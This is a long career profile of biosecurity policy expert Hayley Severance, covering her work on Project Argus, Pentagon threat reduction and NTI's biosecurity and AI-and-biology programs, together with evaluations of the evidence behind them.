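# Hayley Severance: career in biosecurity policy at the Nuclear Threat Initiative

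## Education and US government work before 2018

Hayley Severance is an epidemiologist who works to prevent biological catastrophes, whether they come from nature, a laboratory accident or an attack. She is deputy vice president of the biological program at the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit security organization in Washington. She joined NTI in May 2018 after working for the US Department of Defense for several years.

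Former US senator Sam Nunn and the media entrepreneur Ted Turner founded NTI in 2001. The organization works on biological threats and emerging technologies as well as nuclear weapons, and its biological team is called NTI | bio. A law that Nunn co-sponsored in 1991 created the defense program in which Severance worked before 2018.

The terms biosafety and biosecurity recur throughout Severance's career. Biosafety means measures that prevent accidental exposure to, or release of, dangerous biological agents, such as a filtered cabinet that keeps a technician from inhaling a bacterium. Biosecurity means measures that prevent theft, misuse or deliberate release of those agents, such as a lock on the freezer where they are stored, and measures that prevent misuse of the knowledge and tools to make them. Severance made the same distinction in an interview for NTI's 20th anniversary.

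### Degrees and first jobs

NTI's biography page, *Hayley Severance*, gives the fullest outline of Severance's early career. She earned a bachelor's degree in public health from Rutgers University's school of planning and public policy, then a master's in public health from George Washington University, specializing in infectious disease epidemiology. NTI doesn't date the degrees, but The Org's *Hayley Severance*, a career summary on an organization-chart site, dates them to 2007 and 2009.

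Severance also planned and led networking and fundraising events for the Campaign for Public Health, a group that sought support for the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The guests were public health officials, members of Congress and company leaders. She first worked on detecting dangerous outbreaks at Georgetown University, on a surveillance system called Project Argus.

### Project Argus

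Argus searched news published outside the United States for signs that people were reacting to an outbreak, such as school closures, crowded hospitals, and local press coverage. These signs often appear before official reports, which are slow because a doctor has to suspect a disease, a laboratory has to confirm it, and a government has to decide to announce it.

The project's director described the design to a Senate subcommittee in October 2007. According to *Statement by James M. Wilson V, MD* (Wilson, 2007), work began in 2004 with money from the Department of Homeland Security and a technology office of the US intelligence agencies. Analysts looked for environmental conditions that favor an outbreak, reports of disease in people or animals, and signs of social disruption. Teams of three to six analysts each covered one of nine world regions and summarized what they found in local-language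 sources. Senior analysts trained in fields such as medicine and epidemiology then checked the summaries against what was normal for the place and wrote daily assessments for each country.

Argus issued advisories, watches and warnings, in rising order of concern, a format borrowed from weather forecasting. On an average day in 2007, it had 15 advisories, five watches and two warnings active, along with about 2,200 open case files. Analysts did not decide how anyone should respond to an event. The system was mainly meant to prompt federal agencies to decide whether to ask someone on the ground to check.

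Wilson gave the senators several examples of early detection, saying that in August 2007 Argus was the first to report signs of an Ebola epidemic in the Kasai region of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, and the first to notify the US government of sick cattle in Surrey, England, which turned out to have foot-and-mouth disease. The second claim is only about who told the US government first, and British veterinarians may already have known about the cattle. Wilson was also asking Congress to continue the project, which had secure funding only until July 2008.

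*Event-based internet biosurveillance* (Nelson, Yang and colleagues, 2012) tested Argus against World Health Organization (WHO) data on the 2009 H1N1 influenza pandemic. By then, software was collecting several thousand articles a day and picking out likely candidates for review by hand by regional experts, who together read about 40 languages. Argus reported the first confirmed case before WHO in 42 of the 64 countries compared, on the same day in 21, and two days later in one, the Bahamas. In 30 of the 42 countries, its lead was only one or two days. The comparison also somewhat favors Argus, because local news can report a health ministry's announcement before a WHO bulletin does, and the study did not compare Argus with the ministries' own announcements.

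Nelson and colleagues, most of whom worked on Argus or alongside it at Georgetown, also tested whether the system's alerts rose and fell with the pandemic. The alerts fell into 15 categories, including strained hospitals, changes in health policy and border closures. Over 18 weeks, five categories correlated significantly with WHO's weekly case counts, and the sum of those five had a correlation of 0.81, where 1 would be a perfect match. That figure is inflated because it includes only the categories that had already correlated significantly. All the alerts combined had a correlation of 0.66, which is still a real relationship.

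*Factors Influencing Performance of Internet-Based Biosurveillance Systems Used in Epidemic Intelligence* (Barboza, Vaillant and colleagues, 2014) reports a more independent test from France. Epidemiologists at the French public health institute searched six surveillance systems for 86 verified disease events from the institute's 2010 weekly bulletins. Two Argus researchers were co-authors but did not do the searching. Argus had detected 79 of the 86 events (92%), including 61 (71% of the 86) before the bulletin came out. Its score for detecting events before the bulletin was the lowest of the six, but the differences between systems were small enough that they could have been due to chance.

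Argus did much better once the researchers excluded signals that one system had relayed from another. It then found 70% of the events early, against 43% to 51% for the three systems that relied mainly on automation. Across all six systems, those with human analysts scored 53% higher on this measure after adjustment for language, region and type of disease. The people reading local news, the expensive part of the design, therefore seem to have improved its results.

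Neither study measured false alarms. Barboza and colleagues searched for events they already knew to be real, which shows that the information was in the system, but not that a user would have noticed it in time. Argus produced about 22,000 reports on the H1N1 pandemic alone in roughly a year, and Nelson and colleagues acknowledged that such quantities can overwhelm users.

Severance was an analyst in operational research and development on the project and is not an author of either study. NTI does not give dates for the job, but The Org says it began in 2009, the year of the H1N1 pandemic. Lianne Parr, a colleague who worked as an Argus analyst while studying at Georgetown, recalled following the emergence of H1N1 in Mexico and cholera in Haiti.

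### The Cooperative Biological Engagement Program

Before 2012 Severance also worked for the consulting firm Booz Allen, with assignments at the Department of Veterans Affairs, the Department of Health and Human Services and the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). The IRS is an unexpected client for an epidemiologist, which suggests that at least some of this work was general consulting. In 2012 she returned to disease surveillance, joining the Cooperative Biological Engagement Program at the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, a funder of Argus and the Pentagon agency that deals with weapons of mass destruction.

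That program grew out of the collapse of the Soviet Union. After a failed coup in Moscow in August 1991, Congress feared that the Soviet government would lose control of its nuclear weapons. Senators Nunn and Richard Lugar proposed that the United States help to secure and destroy them, and Congress authorized up to $400 million from the defense budget, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Evolution of Cooperative Threat Reduction*. The effort, which became known as Cooperative Threat Reduction, was unusual because one military paid for the disarmament of its former rival with that rival's consent.

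Biological weapons were harder to deal with than missiles because much of the danger lay in what people knew. The National Academies' *A Strategic Vision for Biological Threat Reduction* (2020) describes two approaches. The United States, Britain and Russia first tried negotiation and inspection under a September 1992 agreement, but this failed for lack of trust. By the time inspectors reached Russia in 1994, the defense ministry had stopped funding its biological warfare laboratories, and scientists with dangerous skills were going unpaid. The second approach was to give them other work. An international center in Moscow, set up in 1994, used foreign money to fund civilian research projects and engaged more than 70,000 former weapons scientists of all kinds over two decades.

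The National Academies concluded that this cooperation between scientists reduced the risk of proliferation where negotiation and inspection had failed. That is plausible, but the Pentagon's biological program alone sponsored the study, and nobody can observe how many scientists would otherwise have sold their knowledge.

After the attacks of September 11, 2001 and the anthrax letters that followed, the Pentagon's threat-reduction program shifted its focus to terrorists and expanded beyond the former Soviet Union. By 2013 the Pentagon was spending roughly as much on threat reduction outside the region as inside it. The biological program grew with this shift and made up nearly 60% of the Pentagon's threat-reduction effort in the fiscal year 2016 budget request, according to the Congressional Research Service. Severance arrived as a program built for Soviet weapons plants was becoming a global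 one for laboratories and disease surveillance.

In former Soviet countries, the program demolished weapons plants, moved scattered collections of dangerous pathogens into fewer places and paid for peaceful research, as *Toward the Development of a Sustainable Scientific Research Culture in Azerbaijan (2011–2015)* describes. In Azerbaijan it also built 12 laboratories and trained more than 150 health professionals, according to Martin Adams, a former participant, in the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Emerging Leaders in Biosecurity Initiative Class of 2017 Yearbook* (2022). In Kazakhstan it paid for a central reference laboratory. By 2019 the program, also called the Biological Threat Reduction Program, was running in more than 40 countries, according to *A Case History in Cooperative Biological Research*.

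A defense agency pays for disease surveillance because an attack with plague or anthrax would at first look like any other outbreak, with sick people turning up at a clinic. A country that can detect, diagnose and report a natural outbreak has most of what it needs to catch a deliberate one. Success is hard to measure, however, because attacks that did not happen can't be counted the way destroyed missiles can. Congress has repeatedly asked what metrics the threat-reduction programs use.

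From 2012 to 2014, Severance was the subject matter expert in epidemiology on the program's biosurveillance team. According to NTI, she assessed other countries' systems for biological surveillance, detection and response, then worked out how the program could meet its goals in biosafety and biosecurity, joint research, and surveillance. Such an assessment examines whether a rural clinic would notice a case of disease, whether a laboratory could identify the pathogen, whether the result would reach the ministry, and whether anyone would act on it. A weakness at any stage can waste money spent on the others. Neither NTI nor the yearbook entry from her fellowship names the countries she assessed, so her advice cannot be traced to a particular laboratory or reform.

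The program has also faced allegations that US biological cooperation in Ukraine, Georgia and Kazakhstan was military. The Congressional Research Service's *Biological Security Engagement in Ukraine* addressed these allegations in 2022. The Defense Threat Reduction Agency strongly denies any weapons-related work. Severance later publicly defended cooperative programs of this kind.

### The Pentagon policy office

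Severance next moved from the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, which ran the program, to the office that set its direction, under the Deputy Assistant Secretary of Defense for Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction. NTI gives her title there as senior policy advisor but does not state who employed her. The Center for Health Security's *ELBI 2016 Yearbook* (2022), in an entry from her fellowship year, describes her as a "support contractor" in the policy office and places her earlier agency job under a support contract as well. She therefore did at least some of her government work as a contractor rather than a government employee, though this is little indication of how much influence she had, since contractors do a good deal of the Pentagon's staff work.

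In one of her two roles in the office, lead for biological threat reduction, she advised the policy director of Cooperative Threat Reduction on strategic guidance for the biological program in Europe, Africa, the Middle East and Central Asia, and the Pacific. Such guidance sets out the purpose of the agency's projects and where they matter most, and the agency then designs and pays for them. Severance, who had earlier assessed surveillance systems for the agency, now helped decide the purpose of such assessments.

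The other role concerned the Global Health Security Agenda, an international partnership launched in 2014 to help countries prevent, detect and respond to infectious disease. The United States committed to helping at least 30 countries meet the partnership's targets. Civilian health agencies had most of the expertise for this, but the Pentagon already funded laboratories and disease surveillance abroad, and it needed to decide what to contribute and how to explain a military presence in a health program. Severance coordinated that work. She refined the department's message about its role, sought support from its senior officials, prepared them for international summits and represented the policy office in meetings on the agenda. In February 2016 she was scheduled to speak about biodefense and security in the agenda at a research meeting of the American Society for Microbiology.

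Sources differ on how senior this job was. According to NTI's current biography, Severance led the department's efforts to advance the US commitment. According to NTI's earlier notice of her appointment as senior director, she advanced the department's contributions to it. The yearbook calls her the policy lead at "AO-level", meaning action officer, the Pentagon's term for the staff member who handles an issue day to day. An Air Force officer in the same office, Lt. Col. Reid Orth, also worked on the agenda. The yearbook's account is the most detailed and the closest in time, and it fits a working-level coordinator who prepared decisions for more senior people.

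Severance was a 2016 fellow of the Emerging Leaders in Biosecurity Initiative, a part-time program for people already working or studying in the field. The UPMC Center for Health Security (2016), now part of Johns Hopkins University, chose 28 fellows that year from science, medicine, law, the military and other backgrounds. The center had founded the fellowship in 2012 with support from the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, where Severance began working that same year. White House staff briefed the 2016 fellows on subjects including the US response to Ebola at their first workshop, in Washington.

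## Building international biosecurity at NTI, 2018 to 2022

Severance joined NTI as a senior program officer in May 2018, when it was expanding its biological team under vice president Elizabeth (Beth) Cameron. According to NTI, she oversaw an international forum called the Global Biosecurity Dialogue, a competition for young professionals, and the team's advocacy for health security over the next three years. She had worked at the Pentagon on a program that could pay for laboratories abroad. NTI had no comparable budget and no authority over any government, so much of her new work was getting officials, experts and funders to agree on what to do.

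### The Global Biosecurity Dialogue

NTI started the Global Biosecurity Dialogue in 2018 because it thought governments were neglecting biosecurity. Its slides from that August, *Global Biosecurity Dialogue* (2018), give the results of assessments in 62 countries. Only 3% had a sustainable capability in biosafety and biosecurity, and 70% had little or none.

The first meeting, in London, brought together more than 60 people from fields including public health, defense, agriculture and law enforcement. They proposed work on policy, practical capability and emerging risks. NTI planned to convene the group once or twice a year. Participants would identify what was hindering biosecurity in a country or region, propose a fix, look for partners, and report progress at later meetings. One problem was the delay between an assessment that finds a weakness and a funded plan. NTI suggested bringing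 donors in while a country was still writing its plan. Canada's foreign ministry and the grantmaker Open Philanthropy paid for the project.

Severance explained the Dialogue's informal format in her 2021 interview for NTI's 20th anniversary. Country representatives give formal statements at many meetings in the field, and though she considered those meetings important, she wanted the Dialogue to allow more creative discussion. Informality also has a practical advantage, because a diplomat reading out an approved statement can't easily admit that nobody in their country is responsible for laboratory security. The drawback is that the results weren't binding, so a government that dropped a promised action faced little consequence beyond some awkwardness at the next meeting.

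The Dialogue moved online during the pandemic and met in person again in Cape Town in November 2022, with about 50 participants. NTI later set up another international forum, the AIxBio Global Forum, for risks involving both AI and biology.

According to NTI, Severance presented the Dialogue as a "game-changing" approach at a June 2019 conference in Sydney that drew more than 800 experts and officials. The best evidence for that description comes from Africa.

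### The Africa CDC initiative

The African Union and its public health agency, the Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention (Africa CDC), hosted the second Dialogue in Addis Ababa from May 7 to 9, 2019. According to NTI (2019), more than 80 senior officials from 43 countries and from international and non-governmental organizations took part. They developed four new proposals for improving biosecurity policy, building countries' capabilities, and identifying and reducing emerging risks.

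The meeting also launched an Africa CDC initiative to strengthen biosafety and biosecurity across the continent, a commitment an African Union commissioner had announced in London the year before. In June, more than 50 experts from southern Africa met in Johannesburg for the first technical workshop. They worked toward a common framework for listing the most dangerous pathogens and toxins, and for the accompanying laws. Such a list is a sensible place to start, because a law on laboratory security has to specify which organisms it covers. The workshop's partners included the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, whose biological program Severance had worked on.

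The initiative has lasted. Ngailo (2026) reports in *Africa CDC Unveils New Biosafety and Biosecurity Strategy* that Africa CDC introduced its first continental strategy in 2021 and has trained and certified more than 650 professionals since 2022. It has also set up regional centers of excellence and five regional working groups. A second strategy, for 2026 to 2030, aims to make countries' own systems sustainable. The strategy's seven priorities include legislation, laboratories, workforce and long-term financing.

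Those are real achievements, but 650 people is only about 12 for each of the African Union's 55 member states. The figures also measure training and institutions, not whether laboratories are safer. Talkmore Maruta of the African Society for Laboratory Medicine, which worked with Africa CDC on the new strategy, told Ngailo that the real measure is whether countries can use what they have built to prevent, detect and respond to biological threats.

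It is harder to judge how much of this is due to the Dialogue. According to NTI's *Biosecurity Dialogues*, its workshops and strategy work with Africa CDC formed the basis of the initiative. The sequence of events supports that, but the two organizations were close from the start. John Nkengasong, then Africa CDC's director, sat on NTI | bio's advisory group. Severance gave Africa CDC much of the credit in the interview, saying its commitment had taken the work further than NTI had envisioned.

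### The Next Generation for Biosecurity Competition

The competition began in 2017, a year before Severance arrived. Students and early-career professionals write a joint paper on a set biosecurity problem. The 2022 competition notice, *Participate in the Next Generation for Biosecurity Competition*, required teams of three from at least two countries or regions. Entrants had to be students or have less than five years of professional experience. NTI published the winning paper online and offered the winners the chance to present it at an international conference.

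Nicholas Cropper, Shrestha Rath and Ryan Teo won in 2022 with a paper on the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans biological weapons but has no inspection system. Checking compliance is difficult because the same equipment can make a vaccine or a weapon. According to NTI, the team proposed treating verification as continuous monitoring and assessment of data to judge whether a state intends to comply.

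Severance argued in the interview that younger experts are more used to fast technological change and can help older institutions keep up. She also said past competitors had become leaders and were speaking at international meetings. The competition reached its ninth edition in 2025, with entrants from 19 countries.

### The GHS Index and COVID-19

In October 2019, NTI, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the Economist's research arm published the Global Health Security Index, which scores 195 countries on their capacity to prevent and handle outbreaks. NTI lists the index among Severance's projects but does not describe her role in it. In the interview, she used its figures to argue for more investment.

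Economist Impact's *GHS Index Methodology* (2021) explains how the index scores countries. Researchers answer 171 questions about each country from public information, such as whether it has an emergency plan or oversees dangerous research. They group the answers into 37 indicators and six categories: prevention, detection, response, health system, compliance with international norms, and risk environment. Each category gets a score from 0 to 100, and the overall score is the average of the six. In 2019, experts gave some categories more weight than others. The team switched to equal weights in 2021 because the pandemic had left experts less sure which capacities mattered most.

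The average score was 40.2 in 2019 and 38.9 in 2021. The questions and weights had changed, so the lower score doesn't mean countries got worse. When the team rescored 2019 by the new method, the average was also 38.9, according to People's Archive of Rural India's *Global Health Security Index*, a summary of the 2021 report.

COVID-19 soon gave critics a reason to doubt the index's rankings. In *The Global Health Security Index is not predictive of coronavirus pandemic responses*, Abbey, Khalifa and colleagues (2020) ranked 36 wealthy countries on cases, deaths, testing and recoveries as of May 15, 2020. The United States had the highest index score in the world, 83.5, but came 32nd of the 36. Britain, second on the index, came 35th. New Zealand, which tied for 35th in the world on the index, came first.

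The recovery figures in that comparison are unreliable. New Zealand's recovery rate is 124%, which is impossible, and Norway's is below 1%, probably because of how it kept records. But the United States ranked 31st on cases and 29th on deaths, so its bad result doesn't depend on the recovery data.

Later research is more favorable to the index. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, found that in major European Union countries and Britain, higher scores were associated with higher death rates early in the pandemic but with lower ones by July 2021. Countries with good surveillance also count more of their cases and deaths, which makes them look worse. After correcting for this and holding national income constant, *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* links a 10% higher score to a 13.5% lower infection rate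 100 days after the first reported case.

The evidence is still mixed. Prasiska, Osei and colleagues (2025), in *The Global Health Security Index and Its Role*, reviewed 12 studies of mortality, seven of which found more deaths in countries with higher scores. Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic*, avoided some of the reporting problem by counting all deaths above the normal level in 59 countries. Countries with higher scores had fewer excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, but the relationship weakened within the separate groups of advanced and emerging economies. The index therefore seems to capture much of what makes rich countries resilient in general, but to be much less useful for predicting which of two similar countries will do better.

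Severance answered in the interview that even a high-scoring country remains vulnerable if it lacks "strong and decisive political leadership" and doesn't use its capacities well. This fits the American case, where, as Prasiska and colleagues point out, President Trump and public health experts gave conflicting guidance. But it also supports much of the critics' argument, because if poor leadership can cancel out strong capacity, a high score is weak evidence that a country is ready. Leadership is also an easy explanation to give after the results are known. Economist Impact itself warns against using the index to make predictions, and the index is more defensible as a list of gaps to fix.

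Severance also criticized the cycle of "panic-and-neglect", in which governments spend heavily during a crisis and stop afterward. She supported a new fund that would combine public and philanthropic money and encourage countries to invest in their own health systems.

### From a proposed global body to IBBIS

Citing the index, Severance said in the interview that only about 5% of countries had mechanisms to oversee dual-use research, meaning research with legitimate aims whose results could also be used to cause harm. She thought that biotechnology was moving faster than governments could regulate it, and that the world needed an organization to develop international norms, along with practical tools and incentives for following them. She did not say what the incentives would be, which matters because the organization could not force anyone to comply.

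According to NTI (2021), a January 2020 report by NTI and the World Economic Forum had recommended an international body to set norms for dual-use research. The report also called for a common system for DNA synthesis screening, in which makers of synthetic DNA check their customers' identities and orders. In May 2021, a steering group of more than 15 experts met online to advise NTI on the new body's structure and governance.

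The proposal became the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), which NTI launched at the Munich Security Conference on February 15, 2024 (NTI, 2024). IBBIS is an independent organization based in Geneva, and Piers Millett is its founding executive director. It began with DNA synthesis, a narrower task than overseeing all of the life sciences, but one where companies can use a shared screening tool.

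NTI's interviewer credited Severance with a "leading role" in the effort. The firmest evidence is a *Science and Diplomacy* article proposing IBBIS, which she wrote with Margaret Hamburg, Jaime Yassif and R. Alta Charo, according to NTI's *International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS)*. There is no comparable account of what she did to set up the organization.

### Promotion to senior director

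Cameron left NTI for the White House in early 2021 to rebuild its office for global health security and biodefense. Hamburg returned to NTI as interim vice president that February. She had led its biological program when it began in 2001 and was a former commissioner of the Food and Drug Administration.

Under Hamburg, NTI promoted Severance to senior director. NTI does not give the month, but it wrote in its announcement that she had been a senior program officer for more than three years, so the promotion came no earlier than late May 2021. Her new title already appears in the anniversary interview from the same year. Hamburg said that Severance brought "strategic vision, strong interpersonal skills, and an emphasis on effective teamwork" to the job.

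## How AI entered the work, 2023 to 2026

AI became a distinct subject for NTI | bio in October 2023, when the team published a report on how AI could help people engineer living things. Over the next three years, NTI set up an international forum on the subject, ran a crisis exercise for senior leaders and began publishing regular surveys of the technology. Severance did not write the 2023 report, but she took part in the later work as a panelist, a signatory and a staff member on two AI projects. In early 2026 she was acting head of the team.

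### Deputy vice president

NTI promoted Severance from senior director to deputy vice president between 2021 and mid-2024. It hasn't published a date, but her staff page already listed the new title on June 30, 2024.

Jaime Yassif, a biophysicist who joined NTI in 2019, was the vice president for most of this period. She had managed about $40 million in biosecurity grants at Open Philanthropy and, like Severance, had worked on Cooperative Threat Reduction at the Pentagon. According to NTI's *Jaime Yassif, Ph.D., Named Vice President, Global Biological Policy and Programs*, the vice president oversaw the team's work on catastrophic biological risks, biosecurity, pandemic preparedness and health security. NTI describes the deputy's job more loosely, saying the deputy "supports and leads" the team's efforts.

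NTI has not published how Yassif and Severance divided subjects. Yassif was more visible on AI. She co-wrote the 2023 report, and NTI announced her as a panelist on biosecurity at a forum that Foreign Policy magazine hosted alongside the Munich Security Conference in February 2025. Much of a deputy's work is internal, so Severance's lack of bylines is weak evidence of how much she did.

### The 2023 report

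NTI released *The Convergence of Artificial Intelligence and the Life Sciences* in London, alongside the British government's AI Safety Summit. According to NTI's *Urgent Steps Needed to Safeguard Rapidly Advancing AI-Bioscience Technologies*, the five authors were Sarah Carter, a science policy consultant; Nicole Wheeler of the University of Birmingham; and Sabrina Chwalek, Christopher Isaac and Yassif of NTI. They interviewed more than 30 experts in AI, biosecurity, biotechnology and related fields.

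Wheeler distinguished between two kinds of AI tool. Large language models, such as the one behind ChatGPT, give many people easy access to information about manipulating biological systems, which could increase the number of people able to cause harm. Biological design tools work on biological data such as protein sequences, and could increase the harm that a skilled person can do, for example by helping them create a new toxin or part of a virus. Carter and colleagues expected that malicious actors could soon use some of these capabilities to develop agents more harmful than those found in nature.

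The paper made six recommendations. It called for an international "AI-Bio Forum" to develop and share guardrails for AI models, a more agile approach to national governance, wide adoption of promising guardrails by developers, and research into other guardrails. It also recommended stronger controls at the point where a digital design becomes physical material, and the use of AI to prepare for pandemics.

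The control on physical material depends least on AI companies, because a digital design can't infect anyone until somebody makes the DNA. NTI was already working on DNA synthesis screening through the project that became IBBIS. The British government cited the report in its discussion paper for the summit, which is not the same as adopting its recommendations. NTI itself acted on the proposal for a forum.

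### The AIxBio Global Forum

The Forum first met online on April 10 and 11, 2024. NTI brought together more than 25 people, including representatives of the AI companies Anthropic and Google DeepMind and experts from China, India, Nigeria, Britain and the United States. Participants wanted to involve countries without advanced AI of their own. One pointed out that countries will face the risks of AI even if they don't invest to get its benefits.

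NTI's *AIxBio Global Forum* gives three aims: to build a shared understanding of the risks, to develop and spread protective tools and practices, and to get national and global governance adopted. Members who have chosen to be named publicly include Conor Griffin of Google DeepMind, James Diggans of the DNA manufacturer Twist Bioscience, Weiwen Zhang of Tianjin University and Piers Millett of IBBIS. Severance is not among the public members, but NTI lists the Forum as one of her projects, so she is connected to it as staff.

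Two working groups started that autumn and together drew more than 50 experts. The group on biological design tools met on September 25. According to NTI, it discussed attaching a record to each AI-generated design, which could help a DNA manufacturer judge what the customer was trying to do. It also discussed screening designs by their structure or predicted function, as well as by their resemblance to known pathogens and toxins. The other group, on horizon scanning, risk assessment and evaluations, met on October 17 and called for standard ways to test AI models, including third-party tests.

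NTI did not intend to run the Forum indefinitely. Its 2024 white paper, *AIxBio Global Forum Structure and Goals*, compared seven organizations as possible models. One was the International Civil Aviation Organization, a United Nations agency with 193 member countries. Its standards have wide authority but take an average of two years to develop, which NTI thought was probably too slow for AI. An independent body could move faster but would have less influence over global norms. NTI doubted that governments would agree to create a new UN body, so it considered an independent one more feasible for the foreseeable future.

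The goal was to make the Forum a separate organization with its own staff within two to three years, so by 2026 or 2027. This had not happened by November 2026, when NTI still listed the Forum among its own projects. It is too early to call the delay a failure, since IBBIS, which had a narrower task, took four years to go from a published recommendation to a launch.

### The Munich exercise

In February 2025, NTI and the Munich Security Conference, an annual gathering of political and security leaders, held their fifth tabletop exercise together. In the scenario, an extremist group used AI to engineer a new strain of enterovirus, the group of viruses that includes polio. The resulting pandemic caused more than 850 million cases and 60 million deaths.

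O'Prey and Teran, in *Safeguarding Against Global Catastrophe*, reported six findings:

- The scenario was plausible, and experts in technology and counterterrorism thought it worth acting on soon.
- AI was lowering the barriers to making biological weapons and raising the harm they could do.
- Existing security arrangements could not handle AI-enabled biological threats, but there were many points at which to intervene.
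- Developers of AI models could lead in working out safeguards.
- Countries needed an official international forum on these risks.
- Safeguards should not put undue limits on beneficial science.

Based on these findings, O'Prey and Teran recommended that governments, companies and philanthropies fund research on guardrails, and that governments set up institutes for AI safety and security that cover biology. They also called for a global platform to develop and share good practice, and for scientists and security officials to actively use AI in biosecurity and pandemic preparedness.

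An exercise like this can reveal gaps in a response even though the virus is fictional. For example, experienced officials may be unable to agree on who should investigate or who should warn other countries. The exercise can also make an unfamiliar danger concrete for people with the power to act on it.

The exercise can't show how likely the danger is. The designers chose the casualty figures and decided in advance that the extremists would succeed, so participants could not find out whether AI would have helped the group or whether the virus would have spread. The claims that the scenario is plausible and that barriers are falling rest on expert opinion and on evidence from outside the exercise.

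The call for an international forum also warrants some caution, because NTI had recommended one in 2023 and was already running one when it hosted the exercise. Kevin O'Prey and Nikki Teran both came from outside consulting firms, but Teran had also consulted for NTI on the Forum's working groups. The report is better read as the hosts' case for action than as an independent test of that case.

NTI's *Report Launch* lists Severance and Yassif as panelists at the report's online launch, alongside Diggans, Brian Tse of the Chinese AI safety organization Concordia AI, and Elizabeth Cameron, who led NTI | bio when Severance joined. NTI features the report under "Analysis" on both women's staff pages, which suggests that both contributed to it, but NTI does not explain what Severance did on the report or in the exercise.

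### The 2025 statement

In July 2025, the Forum published a statement with more than 35 signatories. Severance and Yassif signed it, as did the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, the geneticist George Church, the computer scientist Andrew Yao and Helen Clark, a former prime minister of New Zealand.

The AIxBio Global Forum's *Statement on Biosecurity Risks* (2025) warned that AI could help malicious actors acquire knowledge and troubleshoot problems, and could eventually help them design pathogens worse than any in nature. It said that designing such pathogens with AI could become feasible within a few years without adequate guardrails, though the timing was uncertain. It also warned that AI could weaken defenses, for example by helping someone evade DNA synthesis screening or make a pathogen resistant to treatment.

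The signatories asked governments, companies, universities, philanthropies and civil society to develop safeguards together, but did not endorse any particular rule. Such a broad request probably made it easier for people from Anthropic, Tsinghua University and the Center for AI Safety to sign the same text. It also means their signatures don't show that they agreed on what to do, only that they shared a concern.

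NTI made more specific proposals of its own in *International Experts Urge Collective Action to Address Emerging AIxBio Risks*. It recommended public and private funding for guardrails and asked research funders to consider biosecurity when awarding grants, including by working with the Bio Funders Compact. It also wanted governments to promote the resulting practices through guidelines, regulation and financial incentives.

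### The horizon scans

Teran wrote the Forum's next major product, a pair of surveys of AI and biology. According to NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scans*, every six months the team reviews published work, consults about 10 to 20 experts and asks the Forum's working group to comment on the draft. NTI lists the first scan on Yassif's staff page but not on Severance's.

For the first scan, *AIxBio Horizon Scan Winter 2025-2026*, published in March 2026, Teran consulted 21 experts in late 2025. The scan reported that leading language models outperformed expert virologists on test questions in the virologists' own specialties. It also cited Evo, a model that works with whole genomes. Evo's developers used it to design 302 new versions of a virus that infects bacteria, and 16 were viable. So AI can write a working viral genome, but about 95% of the designs failed, and the developers had to tune and filter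 the model for that particular virus.

Some experts considered genome models revolutionary, and others found them disappointing. Many biological measurements are scarce, inconsistent or poorly labeled, which limits what a model can learn from them. Models also have trouble with biology that differs greatly from their training data, as an engineered pathogen with new properties might.

In the first scan, Teran expected that within 6 to 18 months, systems would emerge that could design an experiment, run it and use the result to plan the next. Teran (2026) soon reported some support for this forecast in the spring edition of *AIxBio Horizon Scan*, describing how OpenAI's GPT-5 had designed and executed 36,000 experiments in this way with the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. But experts noted that automated laboratories could still handle only specific workflows, not the range of tasks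 a human researcher performs.

The spring scan also covered uplift studies, which measured whether non-experts did better at laboratory work with AI than without it. The Munich exercise could not provide this kind of evidence. Teran described the early results as mixed and considered such studies much more informative about real risk than written tests. In spring 2026, the case that AI was lowering barriers was stronger for knowledge than for practical laboratory skill.

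In April 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI reached more worrying conclusions about their own models. They judged that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 could meaningfully help users who already had some technical background, though neither company thought its model could match expert help in developing a new catastrophic weapon.

Both models came out after Teran had finished the interviews, so the scan needed a supplement before it was published. This is a weakness of the format, because OpenAI was releasing a new GPT-5 model roughly every six weeks, or about four between scans. The scans are more useful for following slower trends, such as the shortage of data, than for judging the latest model.

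### Comparing tests of AI models

Experts told Teran that the field had produced many evaluations without first deciding how much risk was acceptable. Governments still need to know how high a score should be before they act. Two evaluators can also get different results when they test what seems to be the same model, and in 2026 NTI and Concordia AI set up a working group through the Forum to address this.

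NTI's *AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice* (2026) notes that evaluators don't always report whether a model's reasoning effort was set to "high" or "max", though the setting may change its score. The tools available to the model, the safeguards switched on and the scoring method can also affect the score.

The group distinguishes uplift studies from two other kinds of test. A capability evaluation measures how well an AI system performs a task. A safeguard evaluation measures whether the system's protections block harmful help, so the underlying model may still have the dangerous ability even if the result is good. According to NTI, none of the three directly measures biological risk. To conclude that risk has increased, an evaluator must also specify who might attack and how, and show that AI removes an obstacle they would face or makes the harm worse.

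The members come from organizations in China, the European Union, Britain and the United States. They plan to produce a research agenda, a classification of evaluations and a standard reporting template. They will also apply the same finding to a decision about releasing a model, to see whether they disagree about the evidence or about how much risk to accept.

The group does not publish its membership list, and participants may discuss only information that is already lawfully public. This limit on discussion makes it easier for Chinese and Western evaluators to cooperate, especially as some experts feared that export controls could apply to model evaluations. But it also prevents members from comparing unpublished test questions or results, which may be what they most need to explain a discrepancy. The reporting standards will be voluntary. When NTI announced the group, it named another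 staff member, Greg Butchello, as the contact and did not mention Severance.

### New leadership in 2026

Yassif stepped down as vice president at the end of 2025 and stayed on to advise the team. The World Economic Forum's page *Jaime Yassif* gives the new title as senior advisor, while NTI's page *Jaime M. Yassif, PhD* calls the role a consultancy and now lists Yassif as former staff.

Severance led the team in the interim. NTI called her acting vice president when it endorsed the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, which Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced on February 4, 2026. NTI has not given dates for the appointment, but it lasted at most about three months, because a permanent vice president arrived in March.

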